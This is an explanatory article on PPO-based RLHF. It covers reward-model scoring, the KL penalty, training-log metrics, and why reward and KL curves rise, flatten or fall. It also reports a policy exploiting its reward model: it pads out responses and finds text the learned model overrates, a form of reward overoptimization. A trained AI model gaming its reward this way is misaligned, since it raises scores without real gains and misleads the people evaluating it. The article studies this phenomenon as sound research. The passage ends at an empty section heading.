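# Reward and KL curves in PPO-based RLHF, and how to decide when to stop training

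## What an RLHF run optimizes and what its log records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the second model. The classic recipe uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm. People running this training mostly watch two curves. One shows the mean score of the responses, and the other shows the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the language model has moved. Both usually rise, and deciding when to stop requires reading them together and understanding what each one measures.

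### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper in which OpenAI described its InstructGPT models, describes the standard recipe. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, it ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

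A reward model is itself a language model, with its output layer swapped for one that yields a single number per response. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, it predicts that people choose A 50% of the time. That rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training the reward model lowers the loss −log P(preferred response beats rejected response), averaged over the labelers' comparisons, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

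By 2026, this recipe is one of several in use. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards, and covers newer algorithms such as GRPO, GSPO and CISPO as well as PPO. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) is typical of the newer style. It trains with GRPO, which has no value model, and drops the KL penalty on two of its three tasks. PPO remains a baseline for work on learned rewards, as in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), whose new algorithm reached about the same final reward as PPO.

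### One step of PPO

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) describes the four models used in PPO-based RLHF. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. The reward model, also frozen at this stage, scores finished responses. The value model predicts how much reward is still to come partway through a response, and it usually starts as a copy of the reward model.

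At each step, the policy generates a response to every prompt in a batch (512 prompts in the InstructGPT run). The reward model then scores each response at its end-of-sequence token, the special token that marks the end of a text. A response cut off by the length limit lacks this token, so it has no valid score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) gave such responses a fixed score of −1 in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of an early OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts.

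The trainer then penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. The reference model computes the probability it assigns to each token the policy produced. For every token, the trainer takes the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, multiplies the difference by a penalty coefficient λ, and subtracts the result from that token's reward. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), every token's reward includes its KL penalty, and only the last token's also includes the reward model score. Huang and colleagues plot an example in which the final token receives 4.50 points from the reward model and the others receive only their KL penalties.

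That leaves the question of which tokens deserve credit for a good total. PPO answers it with an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better things went than the value model expected. Let V_t be the value model's prediction just before token t and r_t the reward on that token. The surprise at token t is

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

and the advantage adds up this surprise and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a constant factor per token (0.95 for Huang and colleagues). The name of the method is generalized advantage estimation. Its decay factor also goes by λ in most papers, and has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. If the factor is 1, the sum collapses to something simple: where the value model predicted 1.4 and the rest of the response earned 2.0, the advantage is 0.6.

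Only now do the weights change. For each token the trainer computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO then maximizes the average over tokens of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A is the advantage and ε is 0.2 in both the InstructGPT run and the reproduction by Huang and colleagues. For a token with positive advantage, raising its probability helps until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that the expression is flat and the token gives no further push. Tokens with negative advantage stop pushing below 0.8. The clip removes the incentive for a large change within one step, though it does not forbid one, since updates driven by other tokens can still carry a ratio past the limit. Alongside this, the trainer fits the value model to the rewards that actually followed. The next step then starts with fresh samples.

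### KL divergence and the penalized reward

The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref, for a prompt x, is an average over responses y that the policy itself generates:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. At 30 nats, the policy's responses are, on geometric average, about ten trillion times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, but over a 50-token summary this is only 0.6 nats per token, a factor of 1.8 for each. The divergence is averaged over the policy's own samples, so it grows most when the policy gives high probability to text that is improbable under the reference model, as Lambert notes. In practice, a trainer estimates it from one batch, so the logged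 curve has some sampling noise.

Adding up a response's token rewards gives the quantity that PPO maximizes:

r_total = r_RM − λ·KL

Here r_RM is the reward model score, and papers also write λ as β, η or τ. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that model was trained on. Some runs add other terms to the objective. For example, most of the InstructGPT models also trained on pretraining text during PPO to counter drops in performance on public benchmarks, and curves of r_total don't include that term.

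The effect of the KL penalty depends on its coefficient, λ. For a policy with a mean score of 2.0 and a KL of 30 nats, the penalty is 0.03 at λ = 0.001, which leaves a penalized reward of 1.97. At λ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.5 and the penalized reward is 0.5. If more training added 0.2 to the score and 10 nats to the KL, the penalized reward would rise by 0.19 with the smaller coefficient and fall by 0.3 with the larger one. A KL curve that climbs from 30 to 40 nats is therefore consistent with optimizing the objective in the first run, but a sign of trouble in the second.

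Both coefficients come from real runs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) used 0.001 with KL typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually stayed under a tenth of a point. The paper says the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Huang and colleagues used 0.05, and the InstructGPT run used 0.02.

### What the log contains

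Training libraries log a dozen or more metrics during a run. The table lists the ones that matter for reading the curves, by their names in TRL, an open-source training library. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a page in the TRL documentation, defines most of them.

| Quantity | What it records | Name in TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | Mean score of the sampled responses, before any KL penalty | objective/scores |
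| Penalized reward | Score minus λ times KL, the quantity PPO maximizes | objective/rlhf_reward |
| KL from the reference | Divergence of the current policy from the frozen reference model | objective/kl |
| KL between successive policies | How far the latest updates moved the policy | policy/approxkl_avg |
| Entropy | How widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens | objective/entropy and policy/entropy_avg |
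| Response length | Mean number of tokens per response | not on the documented list |
| Clip fraction | Share of the policy updates that the clip constrains | policy/clipfrac_avg |
| Value loss | Squared gap between the value model's predictions and the rewards that followed | loss/value_avg |

Response length is worth adding to the log by hand. Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring it together with KL from the reference model and perplexity, which is higher when the policy assigns lower probability to its own text.

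The two KL rows measure different things and are easy to confuse. KL from the reference compares the policy with a model that never changes, so it accumulates over the run. KL between successive policies compares the policy just before and just after some updates, so it can stay tiny throughout the run while KL from the reference climbs into the tens of nats. The coefficient λ restrains the drift from the reference, while the clip range and the learning rate control the size of each change between successive policies.

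The labels can be confusing. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, a documentation page that covers a similar log, defines "approx_kl" as the KL between the old and new policies. A reader who mistakes it for drift from the starting model would conclude that the policy had barely moved. Textbook PPO can cause further confusion because one variant replaces the clip with a KL penalty. That penalty also has a coefficient, usually called β, but it applies to the KL between successive policies.

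KL and entropy values also depend on whether the log sums or averages over tokens. TRL sums the KL over all tokens of a response, while *One Act, Many Masks* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, tracks it at the token level. The 30 nats in the example would appear as 0.6 in a log that averages over 50 tokens, and if two policies have the same average KL per token, the one that writes longer responses has the higher total. TRL also logs two entropies. The one under "objective" sums over the tokens of the sampled responses, so it tends to grow with length, while the one under "policy" averages over the next-token distributions during the updates.

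### Updates, steps and rounds

The horizontal axis also needs care, because "iteration" has at least three meanings in this literature. A gradient update is a single change to the weights, computed from one minibatch. A step is one cycle of sampling, scoring and updating, and it usually contains several gradient updates. A round is a full cycle of collecting new preferences, retraining the reward model and training a policy against it.

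The InstructGPT run used 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or 500 steps. The trainer split each batch into eight minibatches and made one gradient update on each, for 4,000 updates in total. Huang and colleagues used a million responses in batches of the same size, or about 1,950 steps, and made four updates on each full batch, for about 7,800 in total. So "iteration 2,000" is halfway through the InstructGPT run if an iteration is an update, but just past the end of Huang and colleagues' run if it is a step.

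Papers rarely specify which they mean. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses "iteration" for a cycle of sampling and training. In one experiment of *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), which trains with a different algorithm, an iteration covers the entire dataset, and the whole run has two. "Epoch" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a pass through the prompt set, of which Huang and colleagues make about 8.6 over the run, or a pass through the current batch, of which they make four in every step. When training proceeds in rounds, *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that in practice the reference is often the model that starts each round. The KL curve then falls back to zero at the start of each round, although the policy is as far from the original SFT model as it was just before.

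### Scores have no natural zero or unit

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a single score means nothing without a convention for setting zero. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0, and Huang and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. In such a run, a score of 2 is two points above the reward model's average score for those human-written texts.

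The choice of zero point for the reward scores can still affect training. A fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses is a harsh penalty where ordinary responses score around 4. But Huang and colleagues print one ordinary SFT summary that their largest reward model scores at −3.4, so an unfinished response given −1 would score higher than that summary.

The size of a reward point varies between trained reward models, although in theory a one-point lead always predicts a 73% preference. Anthropic's reward models were well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but slightly under-confident when harmlessness comparisons were included, so a one-point lead meant a somewhat stronger preference than 73%. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons. The mean score on the validation data was 2.1 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.9 for the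 2.8-billion one and 4.8 for the 6.9-billion one. The largest model's scores also spread about 40% more widely than the middle one's. When only the random seed changed, the 2.8-billion model's mean score varied with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

A curve that climbs to 5 under one reward model may therefore reflect less improvement than a curve that climbs to 3 under another. Because λ converts nats into points of score, doubling all the scores makes a given λ restrain the policy half as much. Some trainers also rescale the scores within each batch before PPO uses them, which changes the effective unit during the run. To compare its own reward models, Anthropic added an offset so that all of them had the same mean on a common test set, which aligned their zero points but not their units.

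## How the reward rises and flattens over training

In a typical run, the mean reward model score barely moves for a few steps, climbs quickly, and then grows slowly or stays level for the rest of training. Most published curves roughly follow this pattern, though several skip a phase. When deciding whether to stop, it matters why the curve flattened, because this can happen when the policy has few better responses left to find or when the training setup has slowed its learning.

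### The usual phases

There is little evidence for the warm-up. A short delay would not be surprising, since trainers often raise the learning rate from near zero over the first few steps and the value model's early predictions are poor. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to long runs on math problems, where a program checked the answers instead of a learned reward model. Their curves rise slowly at low compute, but most of the fits leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours because this made them more stable. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained models on automatically checked rewards, and performance began rising almost immediately.

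In the runs by Cui and colleagues, the models made 76% of their eventual gain in the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a plateau for PPO with a learned reward. Its runs generally lasted 150 to 200 steps, and longer runs of up to 400 steps generally didn't improve the score or the policy's win rate any further. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024), the mean score of a 7-billion-parameter model grew steadily under PPO, and the paper mentions no plateau in that run. However, Kutalev and Markoff stopped training when results on standard benchmarks began to drop, so the run may have ended before the score levelled off.

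The step at which one run flattens is a poor guide to when another will. Singhal and colleagues used batches of 64, so 200 steps amount to 12,800 responses, a twentieth of what the InstructGPT run used. The scale of the horizontal axis also changes the curve's apparent shape. If the score rises by the same amount with every doubling of training, the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the same curve rises fast and then seems to level off for a long stretch, although the score has no ceiling.

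### Why the training loss does not show progress

PPO's policy loss does not show progress the way a falling loss does in supervised training, because PPO compares each response's reward with the current policy's average.

At the start of each PPO step, the policy being updated is the one that sampled the responses, so every probability ratio ρ is 1, the clip has no effect, and the objective reduces to the average advantage. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a simplified form of PPO in which a response's advantage is its score minus the policy's expected score on that prompt. In this form, the average advantage is exactly zero, however good or bad the policy is.

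Suppose two responses to a prompt score 1 and 3 early in training, giving them advantages of −1 and +1. Much later, two responses to the same prompt score 4 and 6, and their advantages are again −1 and +1. The average score has risen by three points, but the loss starts at zero both times. The updates within each step raise the objective slightly above zero, and the next batch of samples resets it.

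Errors in the value model can move the average advantage away from zero, but many trainers correct this by subtracting the batch mean. The total loss usually also includes the value loss, which falls as the value model gets better at predicting rewards and can jump when the score starts to climb faster than the value model's predictions adjust. The total loss can therefore fall after the policy has stopped improving, or rise while the policy is improving quickly.

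### The early gains are the easy ones

Before PPO begins, the policy has been trained to imitate demonstrations, without favouring responses that the reward model scores highly. Its responses to a prompt therefore differ considerably in score, and PPO can raise the reward quickly by making the higher-scoring kinds more common. The quickest gains come from features that raise the score on almost every prompt and are easy for the policy to change. Length is the best-documented example. The policy can lengthen all its responses by making the end-of-sequence token less likely, but no single change like this would fix its factual errors.

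Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's gain came from response length. They trained LLaMA-7B models with λ = 0.04 on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack contains preferences between technical answers inferred from upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences. They grouped responses from before and after PPO into 20-token length ranges and compared scores within each range. The average improvement within ranges, weighted by the number of responses in each, estimates the gain that length does not explain.

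| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among responses of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The 2.0% is less reliable than it looks, because PPO had lengthened the WebGPT and Stack responses so much that few groups contained responses from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with λ = 0.12, which kept the WebGPT responses much shorter. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so length still accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the responses were already close to the length limit before PPO, so there was less to gain by lengthening them.

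The preference data favoured length only mildly, with the longer response preferred in 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. The reward models learned a much stronger link. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO without the learned reward model, rewarding responses only for being close to a target length. This length-only PPO beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. OpenAI models judged the comparisons in place of people, and they may themselves be biased toward long answers. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% of the WebGPT comparisons, even though those responses were longer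 than the ones from length-only PPO. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, which pushes the policy to lengthen its responses with more description.

These measurements compare the start of a run with its end, so they don't show that the length gains came first. Kutalev and Markoff, however, report that in their PPO run, response length and score grew together at first, and the score later kept growing through other changes, which they don't identify. Their reward model favored longer summaries, which would have made length an easy way to raise the score early in training. On summaries from the SFT model, it agreed with human assessors 72% of the time when they preferred the longer summary, but only 34% of the time when they preferred the shorter one.

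The easiest feature for the policy to exploit depends on the reward model. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, it gave longer responses slightly lower scores, and PPO training against it did not lengthen the responses. However, they noticed that the outputs eventually began to look strange, which suggests that the policy had found some other shortcut.

### Less difference between responses, less to learn

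Once the policy has made the high-scoring kinds of response common, its samples for a given prompt tend to resemble each other and to earn similar scores. This slows PPO down directly. For one prompt, the gradient of the expected score is

∇E[r] = E[(r − E[r]) · ∇log π(y|x)]

where r is the score of a response y that the policy sampled for the prompt x. The expression in brackets is how far a response scores above or below the policy's average, and it determines how hard the response pushes on the weights. If four responses score 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0, two of them push by a full point. If they score 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, none pushes by more than a tenth.

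Razin and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its responses' scores. The constant depends on response length and on how strongly the weights affect the model's outputs. If the standard deviation falls to an eighth of its value, the bound falls to a quarter. The bound doesn't depend on the average score, so a prompt gives as little gradient when all its responses are equally bad as when they are all equally good. The bound also applies to PPO, with an extra term that is zero at the start of each step.

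Experiments in the same paper support the bound for prompts whose scores vary little from the beginning. On three of seven text-generation datasets, there were many prompts for which GPT-2 or T5's responses all earned nearly the same low reward, and reinforcement learning had limited effect on these prompts. The Adam optimizer didn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. This could also make a reward curve start slowly if, for most prompts, the SFT model's responses to the same prompt are about equally good.

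Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found the same link with learned reward models. They rescaled several rewards to a common range and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against each, using RLOO, a policy gradient algorithm that needs no value model. A reward's variance over the initial policy's responses correlated at 0.98 with the gain in that reward after one pass through the prompts. One reward ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them all similar scores, so its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.63 for the reward model with the highest variance. Training on this reward raised true quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones.

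All of this evidence comes from measuring the spread at the start of training and comparing prompts or reward models, whereas the bend in the reward curve happens over the course of a single run. The 2023 bound holds throughout training, so a shrinking spread must eventually limit the gradient, but neither paper's main experiments track how fast the spread shrinks during a PPO run. With a learned reward, it may shrink only slowly, because the policy can keep finding new kinds of text that the reward model scores even higher.

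Some trainers divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, so the four nearly equal scores of 2.9 to 3.1 change the policy about as much as the widely spread ones did. Kutalev and Markoff used this normalization because it kept PPO stable. They report that when the score's growth slows or stops, the gradient stays about as large as before but becomes chaotic, and the policy gradually deteriorates. The weights can therefore keep changing after the reward curve flattens. Kutalev and Markoff advise stopping early or lowering the learning rate once the score has risen substantially but before the model deteriorates.

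### A falling learning rate and a growing penalty

Many runs lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule, which by itself flattens the reward curve. If the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, the second half of the run accounts for only a quarter of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last tenth for 1%. A score that levels off near the end of such a schedule may have done so because the learning rate became too small, and the same policy might have kept improving at a constant learning rate. Planning for twice as many steps keeps the learning rate high for longer, so the curve flattens later.

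The KL penalty flattens the score in a different way. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the KL is zero, its lowest possible value. Near this point, the KL grows with the square of a small change to the policy, while the score grows in proportion to the change. The first improvements therefore incur almost no penalty. As the policy moves away from the reference model, each further change adds more KL, until the next gain in score is no larger than λ times the KL it adds. In the earlier example, where more training added 0.2 points and 10 nats, the two are equal at λ = 0.02. With a larger coefficient, the added penalty would exceed the gain, so the score levels off even though higher-scoring responses exist.

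In Singhal and colleagues' runs, tripling the KL penalty coefficient λ from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the gain in score from 0.82 to 0.20 on WebGPT and from 0.94 to 0.61 on RLCD. At λ = 0.04, the KL usually fell during the second half of training, which they attribute to the penalty pulling the policy back after it had optimized the reward.

The KL penalty can't be the only cause of the flattening. Cui and colleagues trained without one, as did Khatri and colleagues in their base algorithm, and their curves flattened too.

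### Entropy and performance with automatically checked rewards

A policy can only learn from responses that it samples. If a better kind of answer has a probability of 1%, it appears about once in 100 samples, and PPO can reinforce it. At 0.01%, it appears about once in 10,000 samples, so it may never appear for a given prompt. Training usually lowers the policy's entropy by concentrating probability on responses that already do well, so the policy samples fewer new kinds of responses over time.

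Cui and colleagues measured the link between entropy and performance in reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms, none of which was PPO. Entropy dropped steeply at first and then kept sliding towards zero, while performance on validation problems rose. They fitted the relation as

R = −a·e^H + b

where R is performance, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. When the entropy is used up, H is zero and performance can go no higher than b − a. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for instance, a fall in entropy from 1.0 to 0.5 raises performance from 0.33 to 0.44, and the fall from 0.5 to zero raises it only to 0.50.

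Under the formula, each further unit of entropy lost brings a somewhat smaller gain in performance, but this explains only part of the bend. The runs had lost 73% of their entropy by the time they had made 76% of their gain, so the two moved almost in proportion. Performance gains slowed mainly because entropy fell fast at first and slowly afterwards. Cui and colleagues explain that entropy falls because policy gradient training tends to raise the probability of tokens that are already likely and better than average. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports falling entropy under automatically checked rewards, and found that the models whose entropy fell most had the least reliable confidence in their answers.

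The ceiling b − a applies to runs that don't control entropy. Cui and colleagues devised two methods that restrict updates on the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. According to *Recipe*, a page on this work in the documentation of the open-source training library verl, the methods beat the GRPO baseline by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. This suggests that the baseline runs had flattened below what the models could reach, and so were at least partly stalled in this report's terms.

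### Curves that predict a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues instead related performance to compute, again with automatically checked rewards. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model solving math problems. Every 100 steps they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

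C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the run makes two thirds of its gain by twice C_mid and 90% by nine times C_mid. If B is 2, it makes 80% of its gain by twice C_mid and 90% by three times C_mid.

The S shape makes sense for a reward that is either 0 or 1. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)). This is small when the policy nearly always fails, largest when it succeeds half the time, and small again when it nearly always succeeds. If learning is faster when rewards are more spread out, as argued above, it should be slow, then fast, then slow.

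In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. Comparing training recipes is more useful for interpreting a plateau. Some choices, such as how to average the loss or normalize the advantages, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling, A. Others changed the ceiling itself. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model and problems. Anyone who saw only the lower-precision curve could have mistaken a numerical problem for the limit of the model's ability. Some recipes that looked better early in training had lower ceilings.

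In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such curves predict the rest of a run. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on math problems and once on math and coding problems. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a simpler one to the first 200 steps of each run. The simpler curve has no ceiling and rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Both fitted very well and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The math run followed the simpler curve more closely, but the mixed run levelled off, and the simpler curve increasingly overestimated its performance. It is therefore hard to tell from a good early fit whether a run will plateau. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for math.

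Applying these findings to PPO with a learned reward involves some guesswork. Khatri and colleagues chose their curve partly because it suits bounded quantities such as pass rates. A reward model score has no fixed maximum, so a fitted A may just be the level at which gains from one easy feature run out, before the policy discovers another. Neither set of constants should carry over. The ceiling at zero entropy shouldn't either, because a KL penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference model's more varied output. The loss of spread and exploration should carry over, because it results from learning on the policy's own samples. The warning about ceilings should too, because numerical errors and poor settings can also hold back a PPO run.

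Continued growth in a learned reward score is also weaker evidence that training is still worthwhile than continued growth in the pass rate from a reliable checker. A higher pass rate on unseen problems means that the policy solves more of them, while a learned score can keep rising because the policy has found responses that the reward model overrates.

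## How KL from the reference grows over training

KL from the reference starts at zero because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. Its growth after that depends mainly on the KL penalty. Without a penalty, KL tends to rise faster and faster, even as the reward curve flattens. With a fixed penalty, it eventually levels off and sometimes falls from a peak, while an adaptive penalty holds it near a target.

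### Growth without a penalty

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used PPO without a KL penalty to train policies against reward models of many sizes. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If KL grows this way, a run that reaches 2 nats at step 100 will reach 8 nats at step 200 and 18 at step 300.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that when the policy is close to the reference model, KL grows with the square of the change to the policy, so the square root of KL behaves like a distance.

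If every update moves the policy in the same direction, KL from the reference grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the KL between the policies before and after each step is 0.001 nats. A hundred steps in one direction move the policy 100 times as far as one step, and because KL scales with the square of distance, it becomes 100² times as large, or 10 nats. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, so the policy would move only 10 times as far and the KL would be 0.1 nats. Quadratic growth therefore suggests that the updates keep moving the policy in the same direction. That is plausible when the reward model is frozen, since a feature that raises the score at step 50 usually still raises it at step 150.

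The argument strictly holds only for small changes. A KL of 10 nats over a 50-token response averages 0.2 nats per token, so most next-token distributions may still be close to the reference model's.

Doubling the size of every update quadruples the KL at a given step. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on the change within each step also slows the drift from the starting model. They found lower KL at the same step for a 6-billion-parameter policy than for a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

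A falling learning rate can also flatten the KL curve towards the end of training, even without a KL penalty. If the rate decays linearly to zero and the policy moves in a steady direction, three quarters of the movement happens in the first half of the run. KL at the halfway point is then 56% of its final value, compared with 25% at a constant rate.

KL doesn't always grow quadratically. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows a run of about a million responses in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained using GRPO, with automatically checked rewards and no KL penalty. KL rose and then fluctuated, which he calls a healthy shape. KL may have stopped rising steadily because the updates no longer shared a common direction once many prompts' responses earned similar rewards.

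### Why a fixed penalty gives a resting point

With a fixed λ, there is a best policy at a finite distance from the reference model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for language models, give its form:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score. If two responses differ by one point, the higher-scoring one's factor is 7.4 times as large as the other's at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 times as large at λ = 0.1. Shifting even more probability to high-scoring responses would increase the penalty more than the score.

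The resting point depends strongly on λ. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best policy then has a KL of σ²/(2λ²). With σ = 1, that is 50 nats at λ = 0.1, 200 nats at λ = 0.05 and 500,000 nats at λ = 0.001. Real scores won't follow a normal distribution that far into the tail, so the larger figures aren't predictions, but they show why a run with a very small λ normally ends while KL is still climbing, and why its curve looks much like that of a run without a penalty. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL levelled off only at the higher penalties.

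λ doesn't determine the resting point alone, since the scale and shape of the reward matter as well. *Transforming and Combining Rewards* makes this concrete: *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compared PPO policies at matched values of converged KL. To reach the same KL, it needed a smaller coefficient when it first passed the scores through a function that flattens at the high end. Once a response was good enough, the transformed reward offered little for moving further.

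A level KL curve also doesn't mean the policy has finished improving. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a task with a known reward, in which a 124-million-parameter model continued text with positive sentiment. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them with the formula above. After training on two million continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the best possible at its KL, and longer training largely closed the gap.

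### Why KL can fall during a run

The policy can still improve at a given KL, which helps explain how the penalty could lower KL in the second half of Singhal and colleagues' runs at λ = 0.04. In some settings, they chose the number of steps to allow time for this fall.

An update that makes high-scoring responses more likely also changes wording that doesn't affect the score, which adds KL without adding reward. These changes build up while the score is rising quickly, because the reward dominates the updates. When the gains slow, the penalty has more influence and can undo these changes. KL then falls while the score holds steady, which is a good sign. If the score falls too, the penalty may also be undoing useful changes.

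### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* also attributes irregularities in its results across penalty coefficients to noise in training. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed a target KL and let λ vary:

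e = clip((KL − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

λ_new = λ · (1 + 0.1·e)

The controller calculates how far KL is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and limits this error to 20% in either direction. It then raises λ if KL is too high and lowers it if KL is too low. The table shows one update from λ = 0.1 with a target of 10 nats.

| Measured KL | Relative error | Error after the limit | New λ |
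|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.098 |
| 9 nats | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.099 |
| 10 nats | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 11 nats | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 15 nats | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.102 |

Because of the limit, λ changes by at most 2% per update, so it takes at least 35 updates to double. This keeps one noisy batch from disturbing the run, but it also makes the controller slow. KL starts at zero, so λ shrinks at first. If KL stays below 8 nats for the first 50 updates, λ falls from 0.1 to 0.036. When KL then reaches the target, the penalty is about a third of its original strength, and KL is likely to overshoot before λ recovers. It is therefore normal for the KL curve to show an early hump followed by small swings around the target.

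The controller's slow response can also cause the reward to fall. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO with and without an adaptive controller that started at λ = 0.05. With the controller, the reward began to drop partway through the run. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the KL term came to dominate the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward than the paper's own algorithm, at a much higher KL.

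With an adaptive controller, a flat KL curve shows only that the controller is working, so λ should be plotted too. If λ keeps rising while KL stays on target, the policy would drift further under a constant penalty. A rising λ also makes the penalized reward harder to interpret. At a KL of 10 nats, an increase in λ from 0.036 to 0.1 lowers the penalized reward by 0.64 points even if the responses haven't changed.

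According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed KL coefficient, and many recipes with automatically checked rewards use no KL term. The TRL developers removed the library's adaptive controller when they rewrote the code.

### Replacing the reference model

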